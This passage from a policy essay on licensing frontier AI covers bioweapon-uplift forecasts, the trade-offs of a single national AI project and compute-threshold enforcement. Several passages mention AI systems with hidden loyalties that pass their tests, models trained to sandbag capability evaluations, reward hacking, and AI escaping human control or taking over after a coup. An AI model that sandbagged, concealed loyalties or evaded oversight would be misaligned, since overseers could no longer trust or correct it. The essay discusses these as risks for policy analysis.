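| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Forecasters had underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, but they overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, and the virologists were furthest away.

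The virologists look more accurate on the ratios in the last column, which are calculated from the medians. They greatly overestimated what novices could do in eight weeks, with or without AI, but they expected AI to make the smallest relative difference. Their ratio of 1.3 is close to the trial's pooled estimate for a typical task. The groups of forecasters were small, so the ranking could change in another survey. In interviews for *Virologist Opinions*, other virologists doubted that frontier models could help novices write detailed experimental plans.

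The same people gave a median estimate of 0.3 per cent for the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, this time defined as one that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. By then o3 had matched the best virologists, which experts in the earlier survey had predicted would raise their estimate to 1.5 per cent. The respondents and wording of the two surveys were not identical, but there is little sign that forecasters responded to this capability as those experts had predicted.

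Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, a small change for people who had expected AI to more than double the success rate. They had good reasons not to change their estimates more, since the trial could not rule out a modest effect and did not test experts. The definition of a human-caused outbreak also includes laboratory accidents, which could happen even if AI gave attackers no help.

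Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the risk if a later trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without. The median estimate rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, so the forecasters thought a fivefold uplift would roughly double the risk. They did not expect such a result soon, and their median forecast for the AI group was a success rate of 7 per cent in a 2026 trial and 11 per cent in 2030. It is unclear which way to correct these forecasts, because similar forecasters have so far been too cautious about models and too confident about laboratory work.

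### From capability to risk

The sceptics of 2024 had complained that nobody connected a model's abilities to the later stages of an attack. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, attempts to do that for attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people. The report sorts people into biologists with laboratory doctorates, other science graduates, and everyone else. For small probabilities, the annual chance of an epidemic is roughly

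P = E × Σ [A × L × (1 − O) × R]

A is the number of people in a group, L the share who could make a virus, O the share who would be caught or stopped, and R the share who would try in a given year. E is the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, which Righetti defines as an outbreak with more than 10,000 deaths. The sum runs over the three groups, and multiplying the result by the likely death toll gives expected deaths.

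In Righetti's main scenario, AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them write workable plans. The number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15 per cent to 1.0 per cent, because the newly capable people are less likely to try than the biologists who already had the skills. Without new safeguards, expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

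Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the calculation and gave somewhat lower medians, with the annual risk rising from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. Their agreement adds only a little support, since they were responding to Righetti's framework and evidence. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the higher risk is 0.15 to 13 per cent.

Much of that uncertainty comes from R, for which Righetti assumes that in any year about three science graduates in a hundred million would try to make a virus, and that good AI coaching would double the number. There are too few historical cases to test this. Since the formula multiplies its terms, overestimating R tenfold also overestimates the risk from that group tenfold. Peppin and colleagues had asked for evidence about the whole chain, and Righetti mostly supplies explicit assumptions instead. That is still an advance, because a sceptic can now say which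 number is wrong and work out how much it matters.

The Active Site trial provides direct evidence about L. A rough calculation from its results puts AI's effect on the completion rate for the core tasks between a fall of 10 percentage points and a rise of 7. Righetti's scenario requires a rise of 10 points on a harder virus, so mid-2025 models almost certainly did not give novices like these that much help within eight weeks. The 1.0 per cent figure therefore describes a capability that later models might reach, and no trial has been published that could show whether the 2026 models have reached it.

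Righetti and the sceptics agree more about the evidence of 2025 than their conclusions suggest. Their larger disagreement is over what to do before the next trial. Peppin and colleagues wanted policy to wait for sounder threat models and better tests of them. Righetti argues in the post for METR that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need, because good classifiers take months to build. Early safeguards are easier to justify than early prohibitions, since a developer can loosen a filter that blocks too many harmless questions.

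Ten years without a large epidemic would barely favour the lower estimate of annual risk, 0.3 per cent, over the higher one, 1.5 per cent. The chance of such a decade is 97 per cent at the lower risk and 86 per cent at the higher, though the higher risk implies five times as many expected deaths. The forecasters also disagree widely. In the survey before the laboratory result, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter at 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold difference that the median of 0.3 per cent does not show.

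### Harm beyond biology

Experts who consider AI's risks more broadly do not expect home-made pathogens to cause most mass harm. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of such an event by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70 per cent. Respondents most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They ranked people's deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower, alongside transport accidents.

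The panel's median expert gave a 2 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and a 10 per cent chance if progress was rapid. No trial resembles such an event, so these figures are even less reliable than the biological ones. The expected causes of the smaller disasters are more useful to a legislator. A power company can install a faulty AI system that has passed every test for biological misuse, and a licence that depended only on those tests would not prevent a resulting accident.

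## The risks of concentrating control in one project or one government

If there were fewer AI developers, each might take more care, but each would also hold more power. That trade-off is part of the balancing step of the proportionality test. The arguments on both sides are mostly theoretical, because no government has yet moved all its country's frontier development into one project.

### Why fewer developers might take more care

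*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the clearest formal argument for reducing the number of developers. In its model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is high, winning depends more on capability than on skipping precautions.

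A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0, teams don't care which of them succeeds, and at e = 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more than losing to an equally careful rival. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens 1/n of the time. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

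se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If µ is larger than en, every team takes full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
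| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, and so does giving teams more information. A team that learns it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. But adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

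The model's conclusions depend heavily on its assumptions. In the model, a lone team always wins, so it takes full precautions and never causes a disaster, but real developers can make mistakes even without a rival to hurry them. The model also counts any working AI as a success for its owner, even if the owner uses it to become a dictator, so it cannot show whether a monopoly would avoid that outcome.

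The model also doesn't show that merging teams is better than regulating them. In the formula for s, enmity and the number of teams appear only as a product, so halving the enmity helps as much as halving the number of teams. If a regulator made all five teams in the first row keep s at 0.9, the risk would fall from 60 to 10 per cent with every team still in the race.

The result on information is a bigger problem for supporters of disclosure rules, but it concerns knowledge of rivals' capabilities, which published test scores already reveal, not knowledge of their precautions. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make agreements between teams harder to reach.

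### One Western project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, considers several consequences that the race model omits. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, and "Western" here mostly means American.

A single project would end the rivalry between American companies. Hadshar and Davidson think the gain could be modest, because teams inside one project can still compete and regulation can slow a race without merging the companies. Rivalry also leads companies to look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference.

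A single US project could either reduce or increase the dangers of racing with China. The United States might get further ahead by pooling its chips, and so be able to pause when safety work mattered most. But China might merge its own projects in response, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A merged project might also be slower, with more bureaucracy and fewer new ideas. And politicians who had promoted the project as a way to beat China would find it hard to stop at the crucial moment.

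A single project would have fewer systems to defend against theft and more help from the government. It would also be a more valuable target, so spies would try harder and start earlier, and a very large project would have more staff and buildings to protect. Hadshar and Davidson expect centralisation to improve security more against weaker thieves than against China. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), China has almost certainly penetrated all the American frontier laboratories already, and a national project would also be hard to secure. If that is right, merging the laboratories could bring some of the spies into the new project.

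The strongest argument against a single project is that it would concentrate power. No competitor would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best models to the public, and it would be closer to the government, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. A law could require the project to share its models with many companies and forbid it from lobbying. But a government can repeal that law, whereas a company with competitors has to sell good models to survive.

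Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but they are very unsure. They acknowledge that regulation might fail to slow a race between companies, that several projects might be impossible to secure, and that China might lack the chips to respond.

Critics object that the note gives too little weight to AI escaping human control, since it hardly matters who runs a project if nobody can control what it builds. More projects also mean more chances of a fatal mistake. If five projects each had an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of their AI, the chance of at least one failure would be about 23 per cent. Real projects are not fully independent, because they share methods and can learn from each other's failures. But a single project with all the chips might reach dangerous capabilities sooner, when less safety research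 has been done.

The disagreement depends largely on how likely AI is to escape control. Suppose a permanent dictatorship would be half as bad as losing control of AI. Centralising is then worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of losing control by more than one percentage point for every two it adds to the risk of dictatorship. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of an AI catastrophe of this kind below 10 per cent, so even a perfect project could reduce it by fewer than 10 points. Someone who puts it at 50 per cent could reasonably accept a much larger risk of dictatorship. Hadshar and Davidson say they have not modelled this trade-off.

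They also think that the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A single project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share its models with competing companies. Or several projects could continue, but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. The second arrangement is a form of licensing, so supporters of a state monopoly have to show that it would be better than both licensed competition and an unregulated race. Both arrangements need a competent government, though, and one that could not run a project well might also be bad at regulating several.

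### How AI could help a small group seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, explains why concentrated control of AI is dangerous. Anyone who seizes power illegally has always needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems can do their jobs, a leader no longer needs these people to cooperate.

The AI might also have hidden loyalties. Somebody with access to its training could make it serve one person while appearing to serve the state, and it might pass its tests and be deployed in the army or the civil service before anyone noticed. Finally, a small group might have exclusive access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. The plotters could be a head of state and a few officials, or the executives of a company.

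*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, a blog post from October 2026, questions whether AI can free rulers from depending on other people. AI systems need engineers to maintain and retrain them, and a ruler cannot easily judge the engineers' work. The engineers could delay a warning or degrade a camera feed during a revolt. Most autocracies also have to rent frontier AI from abroad. For example, OpenAI and Oracle will operate the large data centre planned for Abu Dhabi, so the ruler there will depend on American companies.

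This is a good argument that a dictator who rents AI would not succeed easily, but it is weaker against an American project with its own engineers and models. A plotter may also find it easier to win over a few dozen engineers than an army, and will need fewer engineers as AI does more of its own maintenance. Even if a coup succeeded, the plotters would not necessarily be in charge. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that they would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use other people to control it, so a human coup would make it easier for an AI with its own goals to take over. A project that made coups easier could therefore also increase the risk of losing control of AI.

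Licensing and state monopoly affect these dangers differently:

| Danger | Effect of licensing | Effect of a state monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces soldiers and officials | Little direct effect | Gives the AI to people who already command the army |
| Hidden loyalties | Can help, if inspectors are independent | Removes rival developers who might detect them |
| Exclusive access | Can be worse under a licence to release | Leaves one group with the best models |

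Requiring a licence to release a model can increase exclusive access, because the developer's staff and any officials with access can keep using a model that is refused release. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a six-month delay would leave insiders with models that can do tasks about three times as long as the public's models can. Requiring a licence to train a model avoids this problem if the requirement also applies to the government's own projects. Rules on how the army and police use AI address the first danger more directly than either kind of licence.

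Any licence also gives officials a way to put pressure on a developer. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon cancelled its contract and declared its Claude models a supply chain risk, as Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* (2026) recounts. The government usually reserves that label for companies it regards as under Chinese control, such as Huawei. Anthropic could still develop models and sell them to others. A company that needed the same government's permission for its next model would find it harder to refuse such demands, and a state laboratory might not be able to refuse at all. A licensing law could reduce the pressure by fixing the grounds for denying a licence in advance and letting developers appeal to a court.

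### How rival states might respond

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for a national project are also reasons not to start one. Supporters assume that superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work) would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that other states know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that a rival would then see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack before it was finished.

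They see only three ways to avoid this. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely because it needs so much electricity and so many chips. Or the rival might expect to win the race itself, but then the two sides would be too close for either to slow down for safety. Security does not solve the problem, because a rival that can steal the work keeps up and one that cannot has more reason to attack. A state that won could still lose control of its AI, or lose its democracy to the few people in charge of the AI.

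Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. Their illustrative payoffs to one state are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 1 + p. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks p is more than one in nine. But this threshold is low because we assumed that winning alone is worth only 2. If winning alone is worth 9, the threshold rises to one half, and if it is worth more than 10, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Leaders who expected to control their AI and avoid a war might well value winning alone at more than 10.

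Katzke and Futerman illustrate how strong the temptation to build superintelligence can be. In their example, American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own AI, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if they do not. If they think a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control, they will go ahead. To hold back, they would need to be able to verify that China was doing the same.

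In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to interfere with any bid for an AI monopoly, and think this threat could keep the peace. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state could begin by spying on a rival's project, then secretly tamper with its data or model, then attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre itself. Burying data centres would protect them only partly and make them take three to five times as long to build. A desert compound for the best researchers and chips would be visible from space and an obvious target.

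If they are right, a state monopoly might never finish the AI that was supposed to justify it. But deterrence by sabotage has weaknesses. It requires both sides to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance and to notice one in time. Hendrycks and colleagues note that secret sabotage can pass for an ordinary training failure. That lowers the risk of retaliation, but a government that does not know it was attacked has no reason to be deterred.

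Licensing private companies would look less like an attempt to dominate other countries than a state-run project would, since the licences could restrain the companies at home. But a rival would also fear a private American superintelligence, especially if it expected the US government to take over the project. The rival would care less about who owned the project than about how far ahead it was and what the winner was expected to do.

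### The case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in June 2024, in "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*. He considers licensing a category error because it treats superintelligence as a product to regulate, when it will be the country's most important defence project. In his plan, the government need not own the laboratories. The laboratories might "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture with cloud companies and the state, much as Boeing works with the Pentagon, and private firms could develop civilian uses once the danger had passed.

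Much of the argument for a single project concerns security and speed. Aschenbrenner thinks that no private company could keep its models from Chinese spies without strict vetting, constant monitoring and physical protection from the state. Once AI speeds up its own development, officials may have to decide within days, on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay a training run, amid reports that China has stolen the last model. Ordinary regulation would be too slow for this. A merged project could also use some of its lead to work on safety, whereas competing companies would first have to agree to slow down. Aschenbrenner admits he has no confidence that a government would handle such a crisis well.

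The other main argument concerns who commands the AI, and extends the case for the state's monopoly on force. Aschenbrenner would rather trust courts, elections and military traditions that have lasted for centuries than the new governance arrangements of AI companies. The American army could already seize power, but the country's institutions prevent it. However, one safeguard Aschenbrenner lists is that generals refuse illegal orders. AI could remove that safeguard, so the army's past record is weak evidence that institutions would restrain a project whose AI obeys whoever runs it. The builders would have to make the AI itself refuse illegal orders, and someone outside the project would have to check that it did.

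Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) makes a narrower case for government leadership. If progress is fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, and democratic governments have more experience of political power, and more right to it, than a chief executive or shareholders. But the note argues that a coalition of democracies would be better than a single government, because the other members could resist if one became authoritarian. It also proposes a temporary agreement, which members would have to renegotiate after a fixed number of years. The reasons for government leadership count only if that scenario is likely, and the note does not claim that they outweigh the drawbacks.

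Aschenbrenner presents his main claim as a prediction that some kind of government project will exist by 2027 or 2028. Hadshar and Davidson reply that governments can become heavily involved through contracts and partnerships without merging the companies, and that rising costs could reduce the number of developers without leaving only one. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* discusses which step in building AGI the United States could stop China from copying. Its author's start-up built effective software for directing a model's work with only a few engineers in a few months, so the United States would find it hard to keep that step to itself. By December 2026 the government had begun to control which models companies could release, but it had not merged the companies. Aschenbrenner was right to expect more state involvement, but that involvement has not yet required a single project.

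### Designing state control to spread power

In *Locked Down* (2026), Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, also expects the state to take more control, but draws a different conclusion. He argues that governments have absorbed every earlier technology that threatened their monopoly on violence, and that companies can offer only partial assurances about theft and misuse. AI is also easier to control than printing was, because it depends on large data centres and scarce chips. A government could use the best AI to watch for competitors and keep its lead.

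Leicht therefore wants supporters of limited government to help design this control, so that it divides power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside bodies. Without such a design, the likely result is de facto licensing. A licensing statute could improve on that, without requiring a monopoly, if it gave the final decision to a civilian regulator, required reports to the legislature and let independent verifiers examine the evidence.

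The prediction of heavy state involvement doesn't justify state control, and accepting it too readily may help bring it about. But Leicht's advice holds even if such involvement is only fairly likely, because officials who have to improvise in a crisis will probably keep more power for themselves than a legislature would have given them in advance.

### Capture by the companies already in the market

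Companies can gain influence over a licensing body even when power is divided within the government. Economists call this regulatory capture, and it can happen without corruption. The leading developers know most about frontier models, so they supply much of the regulator's advice and many of its staff. They can also afford expensive requirements. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. A compute threshold would exempt most small companies, but not one about to catch up with the leaders, who have most reason to fear such a competitor.

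Thinkable Review's *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations* (2026) proposes avoiding any close cooperation between industry leaders and rule-makers and relying on liability instead. Liability would work well for the hacking incidents the article discusses, which caused no lasting harm, but Shavell's objection about companies that cannot pay damages still applies to catastrophes.

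Capture can also make a licence useless as a safeguard. An official who depends on the leading companies may refuse their competitors and approve whatever the leaders submit. The public would then get less competition and little extra safety. Published criteria, fixed deadlines and verifiers whom the developers do not choose would make favouritism easier to see.

The pressure on officials will grow with the industry's importance. Leicht describes a government that needs the frontier companies for its strategic lead and for the stock market, and companies that accept a good deal of control so they can keep competing. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* (2026), Leicht also argues that giving the government shares in AI companies would backfire. A state with such shares would probably have a conflict of interest, because it would profit whenever its own regulator approved a release.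 Under a state monopoly, the same government would build the model, judge its safety and decide whether the public could learn about the model's faults.

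## Whether a limit on AI development can be enforced

A licence can reduce harm only if it covers the models that could cause it. The regulator needs a trigger that identifies those models in time to prevent harm, and some way to deal with developers who ignore the rule or work in another country.

### Why governments chose training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order used a threshold of 10^26, and state laws kept that figure after President Trump revoked the order.

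An operation is one addition or multiplication. For most language models, a good estimate of the total is

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the token and four more to learn from it. Training a model that uses 500 billion parameters per token on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 operations. An inspector can check this figure against the hardware. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what a well-run Nvidia H100 manages, 30,000 chips need 96 days to complete the training.

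Bommasani and colleagues explain that compute appeals to regulators because there are accepted ways to measure it, developers can estimate it before training, and the data centre operator may be able to confirm it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year, so the paperwork falls on the companies best able to handle it.

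Training compute has become harder to count, however. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a small one, and it is unclear whether the large model's operations should count toward the small model's total. Developers also now use more compute when a model answers questions, which a training total leaves out. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute should serve at most as a simple first filter.

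### How better algorithms erode a fixed threshold

Ho and colleagues, who devised the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimate that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that first took 10^26 training operations would take 10^26 / 6^t after t years.

| Years later | Operations needed | H100s needed for a 96-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 30,000 |
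| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 830 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 140 |

The capability drops below the American threshold at once and below the European one after about 15 months. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, it would take 25 months to drop below the European threshold. An inspector would also find it much harder to notice 830 chips than 30,000.

Some frontier models already fall below the American threshold of 10^26 training operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A licence required only above the threshold would not have covered them. Kaplan added that outsiders had typically overestimated the company's training compute, so a regulator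 without access to its records might not have known that these models were below the threshold.

Estimates by Epoch AI show how loosely compute and capability are now related:

| Model | Released | Training operations | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
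| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Based on compute figures that Epoch AI labels speculative, a 10^26 threshold would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5, which scored higher with less than a seventh of the compute. The European threshold covers GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model that scores 22 points higher.

A legislature could let the regulator change the threshold, but whether it should rise or fall depends on what the licence is for. Belfield expects it to rise over time, so that it affects only a few frontier systems. That would spare smaller developers, but it would also exempt anyone who reached last year's frontier with less computing power. If the aim is to control a particular capability, such as helping novices to build a virus, the threshold would have to fall about sixfold a year, and it would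 soon cover universities and start-ups.

### Triggers based on capability or company size

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Better algorithms lower the loss just as more compute does, so they would not weaken this limit in the way they weaken a limit on compute. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* preferred it to a compute limit for that reason.

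But pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks by trial and error. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, 0.876, but also a lower score, 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. It might also push developers to use more reinforcement learning, where Kaplan warns that badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat.

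A licensing trigger based on tested capability stays effective as training gets cheaper, because it covers any model that passes the danger level. It suits a licence to release much better than a licence to train, because a developer may have built a dangerous model before learning that it needed permission. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the test. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes making tests robust against this as a very difficult open problem.

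Company size is easier to check, and some pending American bills use it. A threshold based on revenue or staff would cover all of a large developer's models, no matter how efficiently they were trained. But Bommasani and colleagues advise against ordinary measures of size, because a small company can build a very influential model, as DeepSeek did, and the threshold might also cover a large company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

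The AI Act's 10^25 threshold is only a default. The regulator can also consider test results, the size of the training data or the number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert it to a model that falls below every numerical threshold. Using several triggers is probably the best way to keep coverage from shrinking, but developers cannot always tell in advance whether the rules will apply to them. That uncertainty is tolerable when the duty is to disclose, but it is a serious defect in a law that makes unlicensed training an offence.

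### How long a national licence could hold a capability back

Even a well-designed licence binds only the developers against whom a government can enforce it. How much that matters depends on how far foreign models, especially open-weight ones, trail the frontier.

In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute measured the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares them on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models released four months before it. In a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

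The simulated networks had no active defenders, and GLM-5.2 had not matched the jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The gap may have stopped narrowing since. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that Z.ai's next model was six to seven months behind on cyber tests in October. Epoch AI had found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months on general capability in early 2026.

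If the United States refused to license the release of a model because of its hacking ability, a foreign model with similar ability might be free to download about half a year later. The delay could be longer, because Chinese developers learn from American releases by training on stronger models' answers (distillation) and copying methods that others have already tested. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind now, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work in these ways. The longer estimate starts from America's roughly 16-fold advantage in compute, which past trends suggest is worth about 13 months. There is little evidence on how much distillation narrows the gap, but the reasoning favours requiring licences for release rather than for training. Keeping a model private makes it harder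 to copy and so delays Chinese developers too, while limits on training would use up part of the American lead.

Six to 14 months is long enough to repair a lot of software if defenders can use the withheld model to find the flaws. Defences against a pathogen can take much longer. A national licence is therefore more useful against hacking than against biological attack, unless other countries adopt similar rules.

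### China's restrictions on its own models

Events in 2026 weakened a common argument against American licensing, that China would publish what the United States held back. In July, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that officials had discussed such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. In October, two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists thresholds that include 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten models on relevant leaderboards.

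The top-ten rule never needs updating, but a model drops off the list once ten better ones exist, even though it is just as dangerous as before.

China's commerce ministry justified the draft partly by the risk that non-state actors would use AI to attack infrastructure, which is close to the American argument about misuse. The controls would apply to model weights and source code, while companies could still sell access to models running on their own servers. But The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* explains that the draft also promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licensing, for exports of open-source AI. Within about a week, The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had permission to open-source their models and authorise their use abroad. Thorbecke,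 in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, concluded that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply, though it was not doing so.

Some Chinese developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their new models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. If this continues, an American licence could hold a capability back for longer than the lag suggests. But Beijing could reverse the policy this would depend on, and neither government can retrieve models people have already downloaded.

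### The case that licensing cannot work

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that malicious developers would ignore a licence requirement, so the government would have to monitor data centres for unlicensed training. As training got cheaper, it would have to monitor ever smaller ones, which would require increasingly draconian surveillance and unprecedented international cooperation. They thought licensing would provide a few years' delay at most. They also warned that if only a few companies could build leading models, thousands of applications would share the same security flaws.

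Their main evidence was that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. At sixfold a year, the same fall takes just over two years, so the problem they described has grown faster than their example implied.

Kapoor and Narayanan's other example, Falcon, is less convincing. Falcon was a leading open language model in 2023, and training it required fewer than 400 chips for two months, at a cost of under $1 million. It used roughly 2.5 × 10^23 operations, a four-hundredth of the American threshold, and was well short of the frontier. The leading American developers in 2026 are still a handful of large companies with known offices, investors and customers, and most would obey a licensing law. The objection applies mainly to the developers behind these leaders. To enforce a licence on them too, a government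 needs control over something they cannot easily do without.

### Chips as a point of control

Supporters of licensing usually propose enforcing it by controlling advanced chips. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use nuclear goods that supplier countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. A government could register every advanced chip, track who owns it, audit large data centres and refuse new chips to a developer who trained without permission. Belfield concedes that the case for chip controls would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to train models across scattered computers. Algorithms have improved, but scattered training has made less progress, and by mid-2026 the largest successful run was at about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale.

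Petrie and colleagues propose building the controls into the chips. Each chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. The second processor could confirm the chip's approximate location from its distance to trusted landmarks. It could also block any job above a set size unless the owner held a current licence, and shut down the chip if the owner missed a required update, perhaps every three months. Opening the enclosure would erase the secret keys needed to prove what the chip has done.

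Parts of this technology exist. Some chips can already encrypt their work and verify some facts about it, though in early 2025 the versions for AI chips could not yet handle jobs spread across many chips. A sealed enclosure that could resist a hostile government was still a research problem. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the technology is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security.

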